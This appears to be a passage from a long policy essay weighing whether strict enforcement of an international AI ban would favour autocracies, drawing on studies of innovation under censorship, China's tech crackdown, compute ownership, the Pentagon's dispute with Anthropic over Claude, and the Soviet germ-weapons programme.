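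Milder forms of monitoring are already spreading through companies. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To obey the June order without cutting everyone off, it would have had to check every user's nationality. Reddie warns that rules on who may use AI turn private companies into gatekeepers that must watch their customers and judge their intentions. A ban on autonomous use would extend that job to every cloud provider.

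Supporters of a training cap reply that it needs none of this, because the authorities can track chips and electricity instead of people. Some critics doubt that even large projects are easy to police. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He notes that China produced advanced chips for Huawei phones within a year of American controls meant to prevent it, and that rival models could reproduce the flaw behind the June order. These examples show that AI capabilities cross borders readily, but not that a company could hide thousands of chips from a government that controls the territory and can question the chips' seller, the building's owner and the power company.

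The reply is therefore persuasive for a training cap, at least until more efficient training makes dangerous runs possible on clusters small enough to hide. It is much less persuasive for a ban on autonomous use, which people can break with equipment they already own. But a democracy could choose to leave that part of the gap open. Police could pursue fraud and hacking through victims' reports and payment records, as they do now, and ignore a shopkeeper whose illegal agent only orders stock. This would allow a lot of leakage but target the kind that does the most harm at home. It would fail against Bostrom's lone offender who can cause a catastrophe, because police would have to act before a victim could report the crime.

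## Whether strict control slows an autocracy's own innovation

Strict policing might reduce the innovation that the ban allows in an autocracy. If that loss were large enough, it would cancel whatever the autocracy gained from having less illegal AI. In the two-country model, c_A stands for this loss in the autocracy and c_D for the corresponding loss in the democracy.

### What counts as an extra loss

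Only the legal work that people abandon because of strict enforcement belongs in c_A, not what an autocracy already loses through censorship and repression.

Under strict control, a programmer may drop a legal tool that drafts replies to customers and build something else, because an inspector might suspect that the tool also sends them. A government that blocked foreign websites to keep out banned software would also cut off people who use those sites for legal research.

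Unpredictable enforcement probably slows innovation more than harsh enforcement does. A company can work right up to a clear legal limit, but it has to stay well back from one that officials might move. Campaign-style enforcement, with its sudden crackdowns, should therefore discourage more legal work for each offender it catches than predictable enforcement does.

Democracies would lose some lawful work too. For example, the filter Anthropic built to get Fable back online blocks some harmless coding requests. Only the excess of c_A over c_D counts towards the objection.

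### Popper's hypothesis and its tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1940s and 1950s that knowledge grows when people are free to criticise ideas and discard the bad ones, and that censorship prevents this. Economists have turned his argument into the testable claim that democracy causes innovation. Democracies patent more than autocracies, but they also tend to be richer and better educated, so the raw comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

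Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tested whether democracy increases innovation, using data from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They compared the change in countries that became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. They found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

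*The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that democracy raised innovation, as measured by patent and trademark applications. The study covered 132 countries between 1980 and 2017 and used panel GMM, a method that draws on past values of the data to help separate cause from effect. The size of the effect depended on other factors such as trade and economic development.

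Some of the disagreement probably comes from these choices. A trademark protects a brand, so a country where many people open shops can register many trademarks without inventing anything. A difference-in-differences estimate also depends heavily on the countries that changed regime, many of which may have had few inventors before or after.

"Democracy" combines several things that may affect innovation differently. In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) tried to separate the effects of pro-market institutions, such as secure property rights, from those of the free flow of information, which they measured by press freedom. They used data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2010. The distinction matters for countries like Singapore, which has one of the world's freest markets but censors heavily.

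Of the two channels, only the flow of information made a clear difference. Yoon and colleagues estimate that a country that rose 12 points on a democracy scale running from −10 to 10 would produce 6.9 percent more patents through the two channels together, with 5.9 of those percentage points coming from freer information. But once they had accounted for both channels, more democracy was associated with fewer patents, and the gain from the two channels offset only about 16 percent of that difference. One possible reason is that autocratic governments can quickly direct money and scientists towards national priorities, as China has done.

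This result helps reconcile the earlier studies, since an overall effect made up of opposing parts could easily be positive in one sample and near zero in another. It also gives a rough size for part of c_A. Enforcing a ban strictly would not change how a country chooses its leaders or sets its research priorities, but it could restrict information. Yoon and colleagues estimate that a fall of about three points on the democracy scale, which would be a considerable tightening, reduces patents by only about 1.5 percent through the information channel.

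Research on universities suggests somewhat larger effects. In *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues examined 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. They found that countries with more academic freedom produced more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. They estimate that a recent decade of declining academic freedom reduced the world's patents by 4.0 to 6.7 percent and its patent citations by 5.9 to 23.5 percent.

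Those figures describe a worldwide decline that was especially pronounced in the most innovative countries, so they don't measure the difference between autocracies and democracies. A ban could also reduce academic freedom in both, because the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft would apply in every member country. They would affect American universities too, perhaps more than Chinese ones, because American universities start with more freedom.

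### What happened when China blocked Google

China's blocking of Google suddenly changed what people in one country could look up, so it gives a cleaner test than comparisons between countries, which mix many influences. Google had closed its Chinese search site in 2010, but people in China could still use its other services until the authorities blocked them all on 1 June 2014.

Zheng and Wang, in *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), studied American patents granted to inventors in China before and after China blocked Google. They compared these with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, who could still use Google. After the block, inventors in China drew on a narrower range of technologies and ideas, and the economic value of their inventions fell. The scientific papers they needed were still online, but Zheng and Wang think Google had helped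 them find and understand material outside their own specialities.

Inventors with many collaborators lost less, presumably because they could ask colleagues instead. After Google withdrew its services, the output of academic economists in mainland China fell by about 28 percent compared with that of economists in neighbouring regions, and it fell most among the best researchers.

China already bears this loss, so it belongs in the baseline and not in c_A. The studies do indicate what harm another block might do. GitHub would be an obvious target under a ban on autonomous use, because programmers share agent software there along with almost every other kind. Blocking it would keep some banned agents out of China but also hinder millions of people who write ordinary software. AI tools that remain legal might reduce the loss, since a chatbot can now explain an unfamiliar field to an engineer,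 which is much of what Google did for inventors in 2014. A training cap, by contrast, would give Beijing little reason to block such sites.

### The crackdown on technology companies

Between 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government cracked down on its largest internet companies after years of leaving them mostly alone. It fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and Chinese technology shares lost about $1 trillion in 2021. The crackdown is probably the best evidence of how investors and founders react when Beijing suddenly enforces rules strictly.

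Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, studied antitrust guidelines that took effect on 7 February 2021. They identified six companies as the main targets, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. They compared 41 industries in which those companies had a strong presence with 127 other industries, over the year before the guidelines and the year after. They left out the six companies' own investments because they wanted to know whether others would take the opportunity to compete.

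Compared with the other industries, the number of investments fell by about 23 percent and the number of new companies by about 17 percent. Rong and colleagues give 26.7 and 18.7 percent because they read the figures directly from a logarithmic scale. The later published version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, reaches the same conclusion. Investment dropped at once, while the fall in new companies became clear only after a couple of months.

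The monthly averages for each industry show where the difference came from.

| Industries | Investments, year before | Investments, year after | New companies, year before | New companies, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 with a strong presence of the six companies | 3.43 | 3.08 | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| 127 others | 3.84 | 5.18 | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Investment in the 41 industries hardly changed. Most of the gap opened because investment in other industries rose by 35 percent, and some of that money may have come from investors who would otherwise have backed internet companies. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much investment China as a whole lost. It may understate the loss of new companies, because the number founded fell in both groups. If the crackdown frightened founders in every industry, the comparison would leave out the part of the decline that both groups shared.

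Rong and colleagues also excluded industries that the government had consistently supported, such as robotics and advanced information technology. Investors were moving into those industries. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the crackdown had left investors with fewer sectors they considered safe, so they competed for the same deals in areas such as chips. Investors joked about start-ups that had raised money with only a PowerPoint presentation. The crackdown was not the only cause of this shift, which had begun in 2018, when the United States stopped its companies from selling technology to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE.

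Total funding held up at first and then fell sharply. Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, according to eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. GlobalData's *Venture capital investment in China startups nosedives 46.4% in 2022* (2023), which counts deals differently, puts venture funding at $107 billion in 2021 and $57.4 billion in 2022. The number of deals fell by only 14.4 percent, so the decline came mostly from investors making fewer very large deals. GlobalData attributes the decline to both China's zero-covid policy and the crackdown, whose effects are hard to separate. The number of new technology start-ups then fell by more than 20 percent from 2022 to 2023, according to government data quoted in The Diplomat (2024).

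The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told Project Syndicate that the crackdown had done little or no good. It seemed to have strengthened the companies it was supposed to restrain, while government-backed funds moved in as private investors left. State money is an imperfect replacement for private investment. In research on 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), government venture funds increased early investment but appeared to reduce the total number of start-ups, because investors concentrated on the favoured industries and neglected the rest.

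A ban on autonomous use could have a similar effect on companies that make legal AI tools, especially if it began with a sudden crackdown. These companies would be close to the ban's target, much as small internet companies were close to Alibaba. But the government could tell investors that it favoured tool AI, and they might then invest more in it than before. Investors got no such assurance about internet companies during the antitrust campaign.

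Emigration would affect relative power more than founders giving up at home, because when a founder moves to California, China loses a company and the United States gains one. Many Chinese researchers have already moved to the United States, but Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, attributes this to higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to far more compute. A training cap would make the compute less of an attraction, because American laboratories could no longer offer the chance to train the largest models.

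### AI-tocracy

The best evidence against the objection comes from China's facial recognition industry, where political control has encouraged innovation. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts and the software records of 7,837 companies.

They found that local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest in their area. The purchases seem to have curbed protests. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in places that had bought substantially more of the technology, and about half as large where the authorities had also bought many more high-resolution cameras.

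Beraja and colleagues then looked at each supplier's first contract with a security agency in an area that had recently had more unrest than usual. Within two years of winning that contract, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. The contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a supplier would start exporting its AI.

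The companies that won police contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, which suggests that the police did not simply choose companies that were already doing well. Contracts with security agencies also led to more new software than contracts with public bodies such as hospitals and schools in areas with similar levels of unrest. Beraja and colleagues think data explains much of the difference. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from such a system in products for shops or banks. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer, and some produced more software too.

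The study leaves open how far this helped China overall. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that new software products are mostly small improvements, and they could not tell whether the growth of facial recognition took engineers away from other kinds of AI. Because they compared companies within China, they also could not detect any effect of repression that held back every company equally. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja said that the results do not contradict earlier evidence that democratic institutions help growth.

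The mechanism also depends on a ruler who wants the technology. Beraja and colleagues see parallels in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments gained power from an invention and paid for more of it. They accept that many technologies do not work this way. Under a ban, the government would be trying to suppress private autonomous AI, so the police would investigate a company that came too close to building it instead of giving it a contract and access to their data.

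The ban could still create some business of the kind that Beraja and colleagues describe. Police would need software to search network traffic and cloud records for illegal agents, and that software could itself be legal tool AI. Chinese companies might become very good at making it and sell it to other governments that had to enforce the same ban. That would reduce c_A, but a country would probably gain less from detection software than it would lose from many industries being nervous about using anything like an agent.

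### Chinese AI and its shortage of chips

China is not far behind the United States in AI, which suggests that political control has not seriously damaged its research. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire described it as probably the best open-weight model in the world. In October, former US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, Wang estimated it at six to nine months.

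Even that lag may have little to do with politics, because Chinese developers have far fewer chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

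That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

China has plenty of electricity and can put up buildings quickly, but it lacks advanced chips. Cottier and Bye blame American export controls for Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency. Huawei's 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much. Huawei also makes fewer chips, so Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Wang estimates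 that the United States has about seven times as much total compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

A rough calculation suggests that this shortage could explain the whole lag. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of its rival's computing power would need about 21 months of progress to make up the difference, and one with a ninth would need two years. Chinese developers are only six to nine months behind, so they have done much better than expected from their chips alone.

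This does not prove that political control is harmless. Chinese developers have had a lot of help from abroad, including smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the answers of American models, which they used to train their own. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three, according to Parekh's (2026) commentary in *AI*. National compute totals are also a poor guide to how much went into any one model. The lag is poor evidence for the objection because a compute shortage imposed from abroad would be enough to cause it, though Chinese developers might have been level with American ones without censorship and crackdowns.

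Political control influences what Chinese developers work on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their interest in other kinds of progress both to the limits on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. Those priorities include the spread of agents, so a ban on autonomous use would force some developers to abandon products they had built with official encouragement. They might then hesitate to believe the next promise that a technology is safe to invest in.

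### How large the loss could be

Under a training cap, c_A would probably be close to zero, since most engineers could carry on as before. The cap would hold back frontier research in China, but also in the United States.

Strictly enforcing a ban on autonomous use could noticeably reduce China's innovation. Suppose that companies working on AI produce a tenth of China's useful innovation, and that strict policing reduces their legal work by a fifth, about as much as the antitrust campaign reduced the number of new companies in the industries it affected. China would then lose 2 percent of its innovation. Tighter control of information might remove another 1.5 percent, based on Yoon and colleagues' estimate of the effect of a three-point fall in democracy. The total of 3 or 4 percent is a guess, and the loss could be several times larger if Beijing blocked GitHub or if many of the best founders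 emigrated. It would also accumulate if the ban lasted for decades.

Even several times that amount would be small next to a sevenfold shortage of compute. It might still matter for leakage, where the other quantities may also be small. In the two-country model's first example, the two countries would be level only if strict policing reduced the autocracy's legal innovation by 6.4 units more than enforcement reduced the democracy's. If the autocracy let its leakage rise to 8 units, a difference of 1.6 units would be enough.

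But an autocracy that tolerated so much illegal use would frighten fewer legal companies, and c_A would shrink. The loss would be largest where policing was strictest, which is also where the autocracy would gain most according to the leakage argument. The loss would therefore limit how much an autocracy could gain from stricter enforcement, but the evidence is too weak to show that it would cancel the gain.

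## Whether national power depends on state programmes or private firms

The enforcement gap exists only among private actors, but it still matters for national power because state and private AI are not separate. Companies own most of the computing power, and armed forces buy their models from companies. If a country's power came mostly from AI that its government built itself, it would hardly matter whose citizens broke the ban more often.

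### Who owns the computing power

In 2019 governments ran the most powerful AI supercomputers. The largest, Summit, belonged to a US government laboratory and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built for an estimated $7 billion. Over the same period the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 to 80 percent, according to Epoch AI. Companies' capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with about 1.8 for governments and universities.

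These figures come from the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 machines built since 2019. The data came mainly from company announcements, published rankings and records of notable AI models. The dataset includes a machine if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading machine when it began operating. A machine counted as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. A mixed category covered joint ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

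The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share may be even higher. The figures are weaker evidence about China, which had about 15 percent of the capacity in the dataset, compared with 75 percent for the United States. China's balance between public and private could be very different without changing the world total much. Counting every company as private would also miss state control of firms such as China Mobile.

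More recent estimates cover who uses the chips, and do not update the split between public and private owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
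| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together these five developers had about 6.1 million. The world had roughly 16 million in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five used a little under 40 percent. Smaller developers, and older uses such as choosing what appears in social media feeds, probably account for much of the rest.

Ownership of computing hardware does not fully determine who can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and governments can rent it too. A state can therefore run a large AI programme without owning any data centres, but it depends on the companies that own them.

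### Claude and the Pentagon

The clearest example of that dependence is the US military's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps to identify targets. The software company Palantir built the system, and in early 2026 it relied partly on Anthropic's Claude. Sources told the Washington Post that Maven was suggesting and ranking targets in real time during the war with Iran, as McNamee reported for Capital Brief.

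Claude's own contribution is less clear. Scientific American reported that it summarised information for the Pentagon but could not fire a weapon. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside autonomous weapons. If people approved each strike, Claude was working much like tool AI, which a ban on autonomous use would probably allow.

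Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had cleared for classified work. In January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that Anthropic might withdraw Claude, or that a safeguard might make it refuse a request during an operation. Michael said that telling the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

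The Pentagon then insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth issued the two designations against Anthropic under separate laws. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour struck down only one, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its systems, according to the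 Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude. Trump had allowed six months, but military users warned that it could take 18 (Capacity, 2026, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*). Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models, and all the Maven work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it has stopped using Claude (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

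The Pentagon replaced Claude in less than eight months, so no single company was indispensable. But it switched to models from other companies, including OpenAI and xAI, rather than building its own. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract records show how closely the leading developers work with the military.

Government staff do not always have access to the best products these companies make. One anonymous US official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. This is only one account, but it illustrates how a government can have worse tools than its own citizens.

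AI companies also get most of their money from private customers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion, so the full value of its contract would have been less than half a percent of one year's revenue. A ban that closed the commercial market would remove most of the income that pays for the models the military uses.

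### Military-civil fusion in China

China's official policy of military-civil fusion aims to share technology, skilled people and facilities between the civilian and military sectors, so that the army can use a commercial company's software, for example, and a defence laboratory can sell its inventions to industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission to direct it in 2017. A law passed in 2017 also requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often, partly because it attracted American sanctions, but they still pursue the same aim.

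Procurement records suggest that the Chinese army buys AI from private companies through tenders. It would have less need to do so if it could simply take whatever a company invents, as American politicians sometimes imply it can. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, examined almost 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many newer private companies won contracts too. These companies often need security clearances, and they compete with state groups that have supplied the army for decades.

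Less is known about the companies that build China's best models. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but this is an accusation from a rival government. In 2024, Chinese military researchers described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. An army can therefore benefit from private firms abroad as well as at home.

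Beijing is not publicly known to have moved a frontier developer's staff and chips into a military programme, but it would probably meet less open resistance than Washington if it tried. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its military business and sued, but kept its restrictions. A Chinese company would find it very hard to do the same in public. The policy is therefore better evidence of how quickly China could transfer private resources than of how much it has transferred so far.

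### Why small projects add little

A narrower form of the objection still holds. Regardless of who owns the data centres, only a government or a very large company can assemble the computing power that the most capable AI needs, so small illegal projects add little to national power.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the largest private cluster that could escape monitoring would have sixteen H100s. Matching the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about 109,000 such clusters, and their owners would still lack the fast connections needed to train one large model together. More efficient training methods would not close this gap, because a state programme could use them too.

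Frontier developers therefore matter most among the three groups of private actors. Ding's theory of technology adoption implies that established businesses could still affect economic strength if thousands of them used banned agents, but no single business would change the military balance. Small firms and individuals would add very little to economic or military strength.

Small illegal users could still do harm. If their use brings almost no benefit, a country with a lot of it is worse off than under the leakage argument. In the two-country model's first example, removing the benefit would increase the democracy's deficit from 6.4 to 14.4. The objection therefore defeats the leakage argument only if small users also do little damage, which the recent wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks makes doubtful.

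The argument is much stronger as a claim about where national power comes from than as one about uneven enforcement. Both governments could probably shut down their frontier developers, so there is almost no enforcement gap among the companies that could add most to national power. What happens to those companies' staff and chips after a shutdown could matter far more.

### Three versions of a ban

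When a government closes a frontier developer, the engineers and chips remain. Whether the government can use them for forbidden AI depends on whom the ban covers.

The amount of computing power that would become available also depends on the type of ban. A training cap would let developers keep serving customers with existing models, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. The other half, used for research and training, came to roughly 870,000 H100s, more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for China's Horinger data centre. A ban on autonomous use could free more chips because developers would also lose some customers.

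The table below compares how much computing power each government could use for forbidden AI. It sets China's total at 1 and America's at 8, midway between the estimates of seven and nine times given earlier. The share of each total that passes to the government is invented.

| Version of the ban | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds states and firms, and both obey | 0 | 0 | Neither |
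| Exempts military and intelligence work; both states take everything | 8 | 1 | United States |
| Exempts military and intelligence work; Washington takes a tenth, Beijing takes everything | 0.8 | 1 | China, slightly |
| Exempts the state in practice; only Beijing takes advantage | 0 | 1 | China |

Chinese developers have come close with far fewer chips, so a ratio of eight to one exaggerates the difference in what the two states could build.

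If a ban bound states as well as firms and both governments obeyed it, neither could get forbidden AI by taking over private companies. They could use the companies' chips only for permitted work, and many of the engineers would have to change fields. The United States would still give up its lead, as it would under any evenly enforced ban.

It would also hold the larger reserve if the agreement collapsed. Concentrating chips and experts under government control could make a restart faster, because officials would no longer have to negotiate with several companies. This is a reason to leave the chips with their owners, under inspection, or to move them to sites that both sides can monitor.

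The objection that private leakage is small compared with state programmes is weakest under this version. If states really do stop, private leakage may still be small, but it is the only forbidden AI left.

Governments often leave defence out of civilian AI rules, as the European Union's AI Act explicitly does. If a ban on autonomous AI similarly exempted military and intelligence work, both states could legally hire the engineers and buy the chips to build it. Scher and colleagues' draft rightly contains no such exemption, because an uncontrollable system would be no safer in an army laboratory than in a company's.

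The United States would begin with a large advantage because it has far more AI chips to transfer to state control. Even if Beijing took over every AI chip in China, Washington could match it by taking over an eighth of America's. But even that might be difficult, because Washington would have to pay for the chips and could not force engineers to stay. In March 2026 a senior robotics engineer left OpenAI over its deal with the Pentagon, citing concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. More might leave if the military were the only customer.

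The cost would be considerable. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly a twentieth of annual US defence spending. The US government could afford this, but only if Congress treated AI as a priority. The Chinese government would face the same loss of commercial income, but it could more easily order state banks and companies to help.

A legal exemption would not protect a military programme from these effects. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that exemptions for defence are "porous" because civilian and military AI share so much technology. Cheverton describes three ways in which civilian rules can affect the armed forces:

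- They can change which products companies sell and which skills people learn. A ban that closed frontier developers would leave the military with fewer suppliers and, in time, fewer trained engineers.
- Courts can interpret them in ways that restrict security work outside combat, such as domestic counterterrorism.
- They can add costs and security risks. A register of civilian models, for example, could help an enemy work out which ones a defence system uses.

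These effects would probably hurt the United States more at first, because its military depends heavily on commercial models and its courts can rule against the government. A full state takeover would reduce dependence on suppliers but not the need to train new engineers. Cheverton wrote about ordinary regulation rather than a ban, and identified possible effects without measuring them. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence agencies, sponsored the paper. The Pentagon's experience with Claude still supports the central point, because one company's rules for its own product disrupted classified military systems without any civilian law.

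A ban would exempt the state in practice if the treaty forbade government programmes but nobody could check or punish them. If both the American and Chinese governments ignored it, the result would resemble a military exemption, and the United States could come out well ahead. If only China ignored it, the Chinese programme would have no American rival, even if it had only a fraction of America's former computing power.

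Strict domestic enforcement would make it more rewarding for a government to cheat through a state programme. If Beijing shut a private laboratory, it would free people and machines that the state programme needed and remove a domestic competitor for both. A government with looser control might fail to close some laboratories, but it would also have fewer people and machines to redirect.

The two-country model treats private leakage and the gains from a state programme as separate, but in this version a crackdown that reduces an autocracy's leakage, L_A, can also increase its gain from cheating, P_A. That increase comes mainly from a few large companies. Closing a frontier developer could give the army hundreds of trained researchers and tens of thousands of chips, whereas arresting a hobbyist with one gaming computer gives it almost nothing.

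A democracy could also absorb private resources into a secret state programme. The US government has more private resources to draw on than China's, and a secret American programme could be far larger than a Chinese one. But it would need the cooperation of companies that have already taken the government to court, and of employees who have publicly opposed some military uses of their work. That makes a secret transfer harder in the United States, though it would do little to prevent an open one if Congress decided to leave the agreement.

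## Whether an autocracy could run a secret state programme under a ban

A government that breaks the ban itself is harder to catch than a company. It controls the police, decides what counts as a state secret, and can lie to most of its staff about their work. Past arms treaties are the best guide to whether other countries would notice, and the most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke for nearly two decades.

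### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or storing germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, and it destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. The Soviet Union also signed the convention, shortly after deciding to build a much larger programme of its own.

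*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces that decision mainly to two men. Yefim Smirnov was the general who ran the army's existing germ-warfare work. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money for genetics, a field in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The official papers are still secret, so Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who did not take part in the decision.

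The Politburo created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Another 15,000 probably worked in the defence ministry's own facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of activity at any Biopreparat site.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an air vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign investigators could not enter the city, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

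American analysts suspected the truth within a year. They had reports from Soviet émigrés, and satellite images and intercepted messages pointed to roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. But they disagreed about how much this proved. An American intelligence committee found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. The department dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production, though it accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks.

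The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was even more sceptical, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He led a team to the city in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. Establishing what had happened took 15 years and required the collapse of the Soviet Union.

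Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the wider programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, but Soviet leaders kept lying about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers from the Kremlin's debate over what to disclose. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information with the United States, but the defence minister objected and the ministry backed down within a week. That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

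British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left even more suspicious. In 1992 Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, also defected, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russia has since gone back to denying this.

The officials also deceived one another. In May 1990 the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. Yeltsin later complained that experts had done everything they could to hide the truth. After he tried to close the programme, the defence ministry kept its institutes running in secret. The leader of an autocracy could therefore sign an AI agreement in good faith and still fail to make the army keep it.

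### Why it stayed hidden for so long

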